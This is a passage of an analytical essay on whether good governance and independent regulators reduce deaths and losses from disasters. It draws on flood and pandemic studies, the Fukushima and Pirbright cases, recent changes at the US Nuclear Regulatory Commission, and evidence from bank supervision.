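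*Does development reduce fatalities from natural disasters?* (Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent, 2013) is the most serious challenge to Kahn's conclusion. It covers 2,171 large floods in 92 countries between 1985 and 2008. Its initial results, like Kahn's, linked higher income and better governance to fewer deaths. Both links disappeared once the analysis allowed for unmeasured differences between countries and for floods in the same country not being independent. For example, if a country with a weak government has deadly floods because of its steep valleys, a simple comparison would make the weak government look like the cause.

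Governance may still have an effect despite this result. Institutions change slowly, so a method that removes lasting differences between countries also removes much of the variation in governance. The remaining variation may be too small to reveal a real benefit.

Elizabeth Tennant's dissertation, *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality*, measures the hazard itself. It covers more than a thousand cyclones from 1979 to 2016 and controls for the number of people exposed to strong winds and heavy rain. Deaths were still lower under more effective national governments. These controls address the possibility that badly governed countries have worse storms, but they don't account for every other difference between the countries.

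The latest large study also supports Kahn. Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues analysed more than 2,000 floods between 2000 and 2018 and tested their model on floods it had not used. In their summary, *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), they estimate that average flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country had New Zealand's democracy, institutional quality and peace, but they advise caution in interpreting the figure. Much of the gain may come from peace, since armed conflict had a stronger predicted effect on deaths than democracy or institutional quality did in the underlying paper, *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding*.

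Vesco and colleagues give one example that was partly a technological accident. Storm Daniel killed over 10,000 people in Libya in 2023. The rain was extreme, but they report that experts mainly blamed years of civil conflict and weak government, which had left the dams at Derna poorly maintained. Similar neglect could be fatal at a chemical works or a reactor.

### COVID-19 as a test of preparedness scores

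The Global Health Security Index was designed to score how well countries were prepared for epidemics, whereas general governance scores were never meant to predict disasters. Its six parts are prevention, early detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, which includes political stability and infrastructure. The first edition appeared in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, and ranked the United States first.

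An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared scores on the index and on a similar set of World Health Organization evaluations with reported Covid-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. Both correlations were weak and in the opposite direction from expected, with somewhat more deaths in countries rated better prepared.

Reported deaths are a poor basis for testing whether well-governed countries suffer smaller disasters, because good surveillance raises both a country's preparedness score and its official death toll. Suppose one country has 100 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and records 90 per cent of them, while another has 200 and records 30 per cent. The official rates are 90 and 60, so the country with twice the death rate looks safer.

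The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) tried to correct for this in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They used modelled estimates of infections and deaths that allowed for under-reporting, and analysed infections per person separately from the share of infected people who died.

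They first estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average in certain respects. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and income. For the share of infected people who died, they included age, body weight, air pollution and income. Age accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between countries in that share.

They then tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society against the adjusted figures, one at a time. Because 28 tests can produce false positives by chance, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0018, instead of the usual 0.05.

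The Global Health Security Index, its components and the World Health Organization's evaluations did not predict infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries with less corruption had fewer infections, as did those where people had more trust in the government or in one another. Trust between people was the strongest of these predictors and accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in infections, compared with 7 per cent for trust in government.

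Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if these links were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by 40 per cent. Trust and low corruption could plausibly reduce infections through vaccination and reduced movement. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, vaccination was higher where trust was higher and corruption lower, and people in less corrupt countries reduced their movements more.

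The 40 per cent figure deserves considerable scepticism. Low trust between people is closely correlated with income inequality and corruption, and testing one measure at a time cannot separate their effects. In addition, the trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic had begun, and governments may have gained trust by handling it well.

### Why later studies reached a different answer

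Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that the association between index scores and death rates reversed when they adjusted for how completely each country counted its deaths. In the reported figures, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with a death rate about 3 per cent higher. After the adjustment, the rate was 7 per cent lower, and after they also adjusted for age, it was 10 per cent lower, though this last estimate is only just distinguishable from no effect. The paper's listed affiliations include the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, but the adjustments are reasonable.

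Results also depend on when deaths are counted. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom through the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores on the index tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55. One possible explanation is that the virus reached busy, well-connected countries first, and their advantages took longer to show.

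Under-reporting and age cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for both. Income probably explains more of it. They also adjusted for income before testing the index, and rich countries tend to have high scores. If preparedness works partly through things that only rich countries can afford, this adjustment removes some of its real benefit. Without the adjustment, however, the estimated benefit of preparedness would include the effects of everything else that wealth buys.

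*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from the pre-pandemic trend, so it did not rely on official COVID-19 counts. Across all 59 countries in the sample, those with higher governance scores had significantly lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were examined separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant.

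The advanced economies scored 58 on average and the emerging ones 47. Suppose excess deaths were 5 per cent in every advanced economy and 15 per cent in every emerging one. Across all the countries, higher scores would then go with fewer excess deaths, even though a higher score made no difference within either group. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index is better at indicating a country's broader capacity than at predicting deaths among similar countries.

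The study split only 59 countries into two groups, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect. The poorest countries are mostly missing because few publish complete monthly death counts. The study also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out well into the pandemic, so it doesn't cleanly test whether the index predicts excess deaths. In 2021 only two of the index's six parts, early detection and the risk environment, were significantly linked to lower excess deaths. The risk environment, which is the part most like a general governance score, also showed the widest gap between the two groups.

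Well-prepared countries appear to have had fewer deaths once researchers counted deaths properly, but much of the advantage seems to have come from being rich and generally capable. It is still unclear whether preparedness helps a country do better than others at the same level of income. The 177 countries also faced the same virus, which killed about 3 in every 1,000 people it infected, so they don't provide 177 independent tests. A deadlier or slower-spreading virus might have produced a different ranking.

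### When the governed activity creates the hazard

Governments do not cause earthquakes, so studies of natural disasters can take the hazard largely as given and measure how many people died. This is harder for reactors, laboratories and banks, because people create these hazards and capable, wealthy countries tend to have more of them.

Nuclear accidents should be compared per reactor, because a well-governed country can be more likely to have an accident simply by having more reactors. Suppose a well-governed country has 50 reactors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage in a year, and a badly governed one has two, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The yearly chance of an accident somewhere in the country is about 1 in 2,000 in the first and 1 in 5,000 in the second, even though each reactor in the first is ten times safer. However, core melts are too rare for a comparison per reactor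 to show much. A similar difficulty arises with wealth and natural disasters. Díaz and Larroulet describe a 2008 study by Paul Raschky in which economic losses fell as poor countries developed but rose again at higher levels of wealth.

The governance indicators are little help in studying the worst reactor accidents. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened before the scores began, and Fukushima Daiichi happened in Japan, which had high scores for government effectiveness and the rule of law. Fukushima shows that a country with high scores can still have a serious weakness at one company or regulator, though one accident cannot show that general institutional quality is useless.

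The disaster studies are more relevant to what happens after an accident than to preventing one. Responding to a radiation release or an escaped virus requires many of the same things as responding to a flood or a pandemic, such as early detection, working hospitals, evacuation, and a public willing to follow official advice. General state capacity and trust could therefore reduce the size of a technological disaster even if they did nothing to prevent it. There is much less evidence on prevention. Neglected dams like those at Derna suggest that a collapsing state is dangerous, but most countries with reactors or advanced laboratories are far from collapse, and the differences between them are smaller.

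Averages are especially misleading for pathogens. Better flood defences protect a country whatever its neighbours do, but a pandemic that began in a laboratory could reach every country, including those with excellent laboratories. If 99 laboratories each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic in a given year and one careless laboratory had a 1 in 100 chance, the careless one would account for about 90 per cent of the total risk. National governance scores contain almost no information about which laboratory is the careless one.

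## Independence from politicians and from industry

General governance scores are a poor guide to individual regulators, so researchers have to examine regulators one by one, and they often look at independence. The basic argument for independence is that officials who could lose their jobs for closing a profitable plant will hesitate to close it. Researchers can test this argument statistically in banking because there are enough banks. For reactors and laboratories, the evidence consists mostly of a few well-documented failures.

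### What makes a regulator independent

A regulator is independent to the extent that:

- its head serves a fixed term, and politicians cannot dismiss him or her over an unwelcome decision;
- it can write technical rules without a minister's approval;
- politicians cannot punish it by cutting its budget;
- it is separate from any body whose job is to promote the industry.

A regulator's legal independence can differ from its independence in practice. A president may pressure a supervisor who has a legally protected term, and a minister with full legal control may by custom leave the inspectors alone.

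Independence from politicians is different from independence from industry. A fixed term protects the head of a regulator from an angry minister, but it doesn't reduce the regulator's reliance on engineers at the companies it regulates, or its officials' hopes of working for those companies later. It could even make capture worse, because a minister who noticed that the regulator had become too lenient could not replace its head.

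### Bank supervisors in 98 countries

The economists Nicolò Fraccaroli, Rhiannon Sowerbutts and Andrew Whitworth scored the legal independence of bank supervisors in 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. Their index, which Sowerbutts describes in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, covers the rules for appointing and removing the agency's head, the agency's separation from government, its freedom to set technical rules, and elected officials' role in approving its budget, but it does not cover independence from the banks.

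An earlier version of the study, *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020), explains why politicians might weaken supervision. Easy credit is popular before an election, and strict supervisors limit it. Politicians may also want banks to lend to politically connected firms, whose loans tend to be bad. The paper cites a study in which such firms defaulted 50 per cent more often than others.

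The main outcome was the share of a bank's loans that were non-performing, which roughly means that the borrowers had stopped paying. On average, each additional unit of independence on the index was associated with a share 0.4 percentage points lower, such as 4.6 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Because the index uses the study's own scale, the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its importance.

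The World Bank article *Does the political independence of banking regulators and supervisors improve financial stability?* reports that this test used more than 2,500 banks in 69 countries, fewer countries than the index covers. The link held for large and small banks, state-owned and private banks, and banks with and without politically connected directors. Banks under more independent supervisors were also further from insolvency by a standard measure.

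The link disappeared when the economists replaced their index with a common measure of central banks' independence in monetary policy. One reason is that the central bank does not supervise banks in about a third of countries. The result is also some evidence against the objection that well-run countries simply have both independent officials and sound banks. If that were the whole explanation, central-bank independence should have predicted fewer bad loans too. This evidence isn't decisive, because an earlier study by other researchers did find sounder banks where central banks were more independent.

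The economists also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that influences independence and could affect bad loans only through it. They conclude that reverse causation and omitted factors do not explain the link. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the chosen factor affects bad loans in no other way, which the data cannot fully test.

The most important limitation for tail risk, as Sowerbutts acknowledges, is that systemic crises are too rare for the team to test whether independence leads to fewer of them. The 2020 version argues that bad loans are the better measure, partly because a list of crises leaves out the ones that supervisors prevented. But a bank can fail with few bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank's main losses in 2023 were on safe government-backed bonds, whose value had fallen as interest rates rose, and its depositors then rushed to withdraw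 their money.

During crises, bad loans rose less where supervisors were more independent, which suggests that independence may limit escalation as well as initial failures. Sowerbutts cautions that this finding is less robust than the main one. The 2020 version also found that banks lent less after reforms that increased independence. Rapid growth in lending often precedes banking crises, so slower lending may reduce tail risk by more than the change in bad loans suggests, though it also denies credit to some sound borrowers.

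Independence helped more where the supervisor was part of the central bank, and it could backfire where supervisors were very powerful. The economists suggest that banks may have captured these powerful supervisors. If so, shielding the supervisors from politicians removed one of the few remaining checks on them.

### Two supervisors for one bank

One possible defence against capture is to give two bodies the same job. Suppose the banks have a 20 per cent chance of capturing any one supervisor. If two supervisors do the same job and the banks must capture each separately, the chance of capturing both is 4 per cent.

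In *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, Fraccaroli tested this idea with data on 116 countries from 1970 to 2016. He compared supervision by the central bank, by a separate agency, and by both together, as in Germany and China. Bad loans were lower when the two shared supervision. The advantage depended on the risk of capture, which he measured using the World Bank's scores for control of corruption. In countries with little corruption, sharing may make no difference.

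The corruption scores begin in 1996 and so cover only part of the study period, which weakens the evidence that the benefit depends on capture. A high corruption score may also reflect bribery in the police or the courts rather than the conduct of bank supervisors.

The 4 per cent figure is also correct only if the two supervisors fail independently. If both recruit from the same banks, use the same consultants or answer to the same finance minister, one influence can weaken both (a common-cause failure). Japan had two nuclear safety bodies before 2011, and neither made the Fukushima plant safe.

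### The Atomic Energy Commission

The American case for separating regulation from promotion began with the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress told it both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to the NRC and promotion to a separate agency, which was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

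Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted the split. The supporters' position makes sense, because a safety approval from a body that also promotes reactors is unlikely to reassure anyone who doubts that reactors are safe.

The split did not immediately change how regulators behaved. The NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and rules. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work. American plants became much safer over the following decades, but it is impossible to tell from the safety record how much of the improvement came from the split, because the accident happened only about four years later and prompted large changes in training, equipment and inspection.

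### Fukushima

Japan kept regulation and promotion together for much longer. Starting in 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated reactors from inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the ministry's other departments. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission, outside the ministry, had the job of checking the agency's work.

Warnings about the Fukushima Daiichi plant accumulated for nearly a decade:

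- In 2002 a government panel on earthquakes concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the deep trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima.
- By 2006 the agency and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.
- In 2008 a calculation for TEPCO based on the panel's work gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime.
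- In 2009 a geologist told one of the agency's expert panels that TEPCO's safety review had neglected a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in the year 869. The agency did not order new defences.

TEPCO gave the agency the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 15 metres. The flood disabled most of the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

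Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In 2012 the inquiry called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, who knew less than the companies and routinely asked them what they wanted before making new rules.

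Two of the inquiry's findings are especially good evidence because they concern what officials did rather than their general attitude. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the American NRC ordered measures at American plants to keep reactors cool if explosions or fires destroyed much of a site. It told the Japanese agency about these measures, but the agency did not pass them on to the companies. The inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

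The request for a justification is evidence against the view that separation is sufficient. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside the promoting ministry but depended on the same companies for technical knowledge. Moving a regulator to another ministry doesn't give it engineers who can challenge the operator's calculations.

Other plants on the same coast show how much the outcome also depended on the company. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above sea level, and all three reactors shut down safely. At Tokai No. 2, further south, the owner had raised a wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published its own tsunami estimate in 2007. The wall was unfinished and one pump failed, but enough backup power survived to cool the reactor. The same weak national regulator oversaw all these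 plants. Its weakness did not make a meltdown inevitable, but it left safety dependent on each owner's judgement, and TEPCO's was poor.

It is still debatable whether a more independent regulator would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable for damages. The majority reasoned that the government would probably have ordered a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation, and that the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction, would have overwhelmed the wall. One of the four judges dissented and argued persuasively that watertight doors and protected generators were also options, and that they could have kept the reactors cool even if water got over a wall.

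In 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Parliament also restricted the authority's officials from returning to posts in the bodies that promote nuclear power.

### Pirbright

Conflicts of interest can arise without any pressure from a powerful industry. In August 2007 cattle on a farm in Surrey, in southern England, caught foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among livestock but very rarely infects people. The virus was a laboratory strain first isolated in 1967 and no longer found in nature. The strain was used at the nearby Pirbright site, where a publicly funded research institute and a vaccine company, Merial, shared some of the drains.

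The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated, and the biologist Brian Spratt led a separate review. The most likely explanation was that live virus in waste water leaked from old, damaged drains into the soil, and construction vehicles then carried contaminated mud off the site. The disease eventually reached eight farms.

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected the site. It was also a major customer of the research institute, whose work it needed to control animal disease. Spratt found that the institute, Merial and Defra had discussed replacing the drains for several years, but nobody had provided the money. Defra could have demanded repairs as a condition of the licence, but as a customer it could expect to bear some of the cost, directly or through higher charges.

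This fits the theory of conflicting roles very well but does not prove that the conflict caused the leak. An inspector with no conflict might also have failed to look underground, and the shared drains gave each party a reason to wait for another to pay. Splitting the roles was still a sensible precaution. After a further review, by Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the Health and Safety Commission, the government moved inspection of the site to HSE, which did not need the institute's research.

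Pirbright is probably the closest of the three cases to the governance of dangerous human pathogens. American funding agencies still oversee much of the riskiest research they pay for, and they may want the results for good reasons, as Defra did. Slaughtering herds and closing footpaths could not contain a virus that spread easily between people.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

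The United States has partly moved away from the 1974 arrangement. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order requires the NRC to reorganise in consultation with staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting initiative, and to revise its regulations with the White House budget office. It also sets deadlines for licensing decisions.

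The order states that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" and presents this as the will of Congress. The 2024 law it quotes is more modest, requiring the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, which a regulator can do without trying to get more reactors built. Other orders from the same month let the energy secretary approve some advanced reactor projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). His department also promotes nuclear power, so for those projects one agency again handles both promotion and approval.

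In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whom he had first nominated in 2020 and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency began work in 1975, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported. Hanson said that Trump gave no cause and had broken the law. A White House spokesperson replied that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

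The Supreme Court has since accepted most of the legal theory behind such dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, it held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The majority reasoned that these officials exercise the president's executive power and so must answer to him. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected members of many independent commissions.

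The ruling did not directly concern the NRC, but *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, 2026).

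On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition". The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, so one of the main American bank supervisors keeps a safeguard that the nuclear regulator has probably lost. The difference is based on the Federal Reserve's history, not on which industry could cause the worse accident.

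Congress still has ways to limit presidential control. One option the Congressional Research Service suggests is requiring a supermajority of commissioners for a decision. Most such commissions reserve some seats for the party out of power, so at least one commissioner from that party would usually have to agree. This would make it harder to force through a reckless approval, but also harder to pass an urgent safety rule.

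Rule-making has also become less independent. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules, and the agency's final rule on designs that other departments have already tested, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, has a section on that process. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had threatened to block bipartisan nuclear legislation over this review and the firing of Hanson. He still supported a package of six nuclear bills in July 2026, partly because of the leadership of the NRC's new chairman, Ho Nieh, according to *Panel approves roster of nuclear energy bills* (Portuondo, 2026).

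Nieh says that the agency shares the administration's aim of faster licensing and is not compromising on safety. Acharya quotes him as saying, "We're not isolating ourselves from the needs and interests of the country." A regulator can work faster without lowering safety, for example by dropping duplicate reviews. But Nieh's assurance would be more credible if the president could not dismiss him for refusing a licence.

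### Narrowing the independent review

Independence inside an agency also depends on experts who can disagree with its leaders. The NRC has had such experts from the start on its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress established to advise on reactor hazards and safety standards. Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum staff and functions the law allows, and to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

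In November 2026 the House passed a bill to change the legal minimum. Under the bill, as described in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, the review committee could decline matters that do not merit its attention. It would focus on noteworthy or novel issues that relate directly to reactor design, matter for safety, and have not already come before it. Democrats had warned that one proposal in the package could sideline independent safety experts, according to Portuondo's earlier report, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills* (2026).

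The same month, the NRC announced its own rule to narrow the reviews. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supported it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). There is a reasonable case for the change, since experts with limited time should not spend it on repeat applications for a design they have already examined.

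Disasters do not always begin with a novel design feature. Fukushima Daiichi's reactors were of a familiar type, and the warning came from new evidence about tsunamis. A committee that followed the bill's criteria strictly might set such evidence aside as a question about the site, or as one it had already settled. The NRC's rule is better on this point because it also covers "emerging safety issues".

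Core damage is so rare that the accident record will not show for decades whether these changes are dangerous. Internal disagreements would give earlier evidence. In its letter of September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked for all "non-concurrences", the formal objections that NRC staff file when they disagree with a decision. A rise in serious objections that managers overruled without a technical answer would be a bad sign, but a fall would be harder to interpret, since staff who fear for their jobs may stop objecting.

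### The harm of not building reactors

Reformers mainly argue that an insulated regulator considers the risks of approving a reactor but not the risks of blocking it. People blame the regulator if a reactor melts down, but nobody blames it for the air pollution deaths when a reactor goes unbuilt and a coal plant runs instead. Executive Order 14300 accuses the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" while neglecting the harm this caution causes. It notes that 133 of the reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It also objects that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, which rewards slow reviews.

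Reactors compare very favourably with coal. In *Electricity generation and health*, Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that air pollution from European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaced coal would prevent about 200 deaths a year. If the reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and a meltdown would kill 10,000 people (far more than died from radiation at Fukushima), the expected toll would be one death a year. A regulator that delayed this reactor by a year to remove the risk entirely would do much more harm than good.

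The conclusion depends on what the reactor replaces. If it replaces gas, the same study's estimates imply about 20 deaths a year rather than 200, and if it replaces wind or solar power, the health benefit nearly disappears. The conclusion also depends on how much of the delay is the regulator's fault. American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 but started commercial operation only in 2023 and 2024, mostly because of construction problems.

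Even if the reformers are right that the NRC has been too cautious, that is mainly a reason to change what the regulator must weigh. Congress can tell it to consider the harm from other sources of power, and an independent commission can then apply that instruction to each plant. Giving the president power to dismiss commissioners, however, lets him influence a decision about a particular reactor. Presidents are also biased toward approving plants, because the benefits may arrive before the next election, while a slightly higher chance of an accident will probably never become visible during their time in office.

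A serious accident would also prevent other reactors from running. After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned more coal and gas, and Germany closed eight within months. Anyone who wants many more reactors therefore has a strong interest in a regulator the public trusts. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that favours nuclear power, responded to Hanson's dismissal by warning that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and threaten to delay the industry's expansion.

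## Supervisors' legal powers, staff and willingness to act

Even an independent regulator can fail to prevent a disaster if it lacks the legal power to make a firm correct a problem, enough capable staff to find the problem, or the willingness to insist. Economists have studied all three in banking. Legal powers on paper predict very little about how safe banks are, whereas staff and willingness to act seem to matter a great deal.

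### Legal powers in 107 countries

The best-known evidence on legal powers comes from *Bank Regulation and Supervision* by Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002), who surveyed bank regulators in 107 countries, mostly in 1999, and combined the answers into indexes. An index of official power measured what the law allowed supervisors to do, such as reorganise a troubled bank or declare it insolvent. Another index measured how well private investors and depositors could monitor banks, based on, for example, whether banks had to have licensed outside audits and disclose how they managed risk.

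Barth and colleagues found that, after controlling for other regulations, countries that gave bank supervisors more power did not have fewer bad loans or a lower chance of a systemic crisis. Countries with better private monitoring had fewer bad loans, and their banks lent more relative to the size of the economy. They tentatively concluded that governments should be wary of relying too heavily on direct supervision and should do more to encourage disclosure. But private monitoring did no better than official power on tail risk, since it had no significant link to systemic crises either.

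The results may be weak because officials can misuse power. A supervisor who can close any bank can also spare a politician's friends or demand bribes. Powerful supervisors were more common in corrupt countries. Greater supervisory power was associated with less bank lending where the government controlled the media, but not in the most open countries. Fraccaroli and his co-authors found that independence could backfire where supervisors were very powerful, which fits this explanation.

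The three economists later extended the work to about 150 countries in a book. Feldman (2006) reviewed it in *Rethinking Bank Regulation* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Feldman worked for a bank supervisor, but the economists had raised most of his objections themselves. The most serious is reverse causation, since a country may strengthen its supervisor because its banks are in trouble. The 2002 study made this problem worse by comparing the rules of 1999 with crises from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Barth and colleagues had earlier data for a few rules and found that these had changed very little, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

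Feldman also objects that the survey recorded formal rules rather than what supervisors did. A supervisor who has the power to close insolvent banks but never uses it gets the same score as one who closes them promptly.

A later study, *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011), partly avoids this objection because it used assessments of how well countries complied with the international standard for bank supervision, which covers practice as well as law. Across more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries, better compliance had no robust link to a bank's Z-score, which measures how large a loss, relative to the usual swings in its profits, would wipe out its capital. It also had no robust link to a Z-score for the whole banking system. Still, an assessor who visits for a few weeks can more easily check whether a supervisor has the right procedures than whether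 it would close a well-connected bank.

### The office that moved from Little Rock

In the early 1980s American savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which mainly took deposits and made home loans, had their own supervisors. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, under a national board in Washington, employed these supervisors. The office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but the Arkansas delegation in Congress blocked a move until its influence declined. In 1983 the national board ordered the office to move "as rapidly as possible" to Dallas, which had better flights.

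The office moved that September, a few months after the decision, and offered its employees little money to relocate. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Only two of the remaining 11 worked in the field, and they divided a region of 550,000 square miles with almost 500 S&Ls. Later in the decade, the normal maximum was three S&Ls per supervisor.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used this as a natural experiment. The S&Ls' behavior had not prompted the office's move, and nobody had intended to weaken supervision. Before the move, the head of the Little Rock office had told the board's chairman that keeping the supervisors was especially important because they were hard to replace. To hold the rules constant, they studied only federally chartered S&Ls (about 170 in the district), which faced the same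 capital requirements and investment limits nationwide.

The economists measured risk as the share of assets in commercial property loans, loans for land and construction, and subsidiaries that could invest in property. Congress had only recently given S&Ls much freedom to make such investments, and most managers had no experience with them. The economists then compared the change in the district with the change elsewhere. For example, if the share rose from 10 to 17 per cent in the district and from 8 to 10 per cent in the rest of the country, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points (7 minus 2). The comparison is valid only if the shares would have continued to change in parallel had the office not moved.

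The actual effect averaged 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets up to mid-1985 and had grown to more than 7 points by the end of that year. S&Ls' capital then averaged only about 3.5 per cent of assets. An S&L with that much capital would have lost all of it if it had put an extra 7 per cent of its assets into risky property and lost half of that investment.

S&Ls in the district also grew 15 to 21 per cent more than others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they used more items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which would not absorb a loss. Excluding these items, their capital was about 1 percentage point of assets lower than it would otherwise have been. An official in Washington who relied on the reported ratios would have thought the district was becoming safer.

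At the beginning of 1986 the other eleven districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. They gave many S&Ls their first full examination in two or three years. Examinations that year more than tripled from 1985, and officials made over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visiting staff arrived. This reversal is important evidence because a rival explanation has to account for both the start of the extra risk-taking in late 1983 and its end in early 1986.

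### Checking for other explanations

The obvious rival explanation is Texas, which had a property boom fed by oil. Kandrac and Schlusche tested it and several others:

- They replaced the national comparison group with S&Ls in the neighbouring Atlanta district, which had started with similar amounts of risky property, and then with individually matched S&Ls. The results were similar.
- They compared Arkansas with Missouri, a neighbouring state under a different office. Neither state depended much on oil. Arkansas S&Ls still took more risk after the move.
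- They removed Texas from the data, which hardly changed the results.
- They checked whether S&Ls with little capital had responded more strongly, as they would have if approaching insolvency had driven them to gamble. There was no difference.

Kandrac and Schlusche also ran a placebo test, which looks for the same effect where the supposed cause was absent. Commercial banks in the five states had the same local economy as the S&Ls and could also lend on commercial property, but they had different supervisors. For each S&L, Kandrac and Schlusche found the two most similar commercial banks in the same district, based on size, capital, deposits and home lending. These banks showed no increase in risky property lending.

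A weakness of the placebo test is that a boom may have tempted commercial banks less than S&Ls, because the banks had long been free to make such loans and the S&Ls had not. The comparison between Arkansas and Missouri avoids this problem, since S&Ls in both states had the same new freedoms. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the loss of oversight caused most of the extra risk. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) attribute the effect to supervision and examination together. Examinations, which a separate staff carried out, also fell by 28 per cent after the move, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from losing the field supervisors alone.

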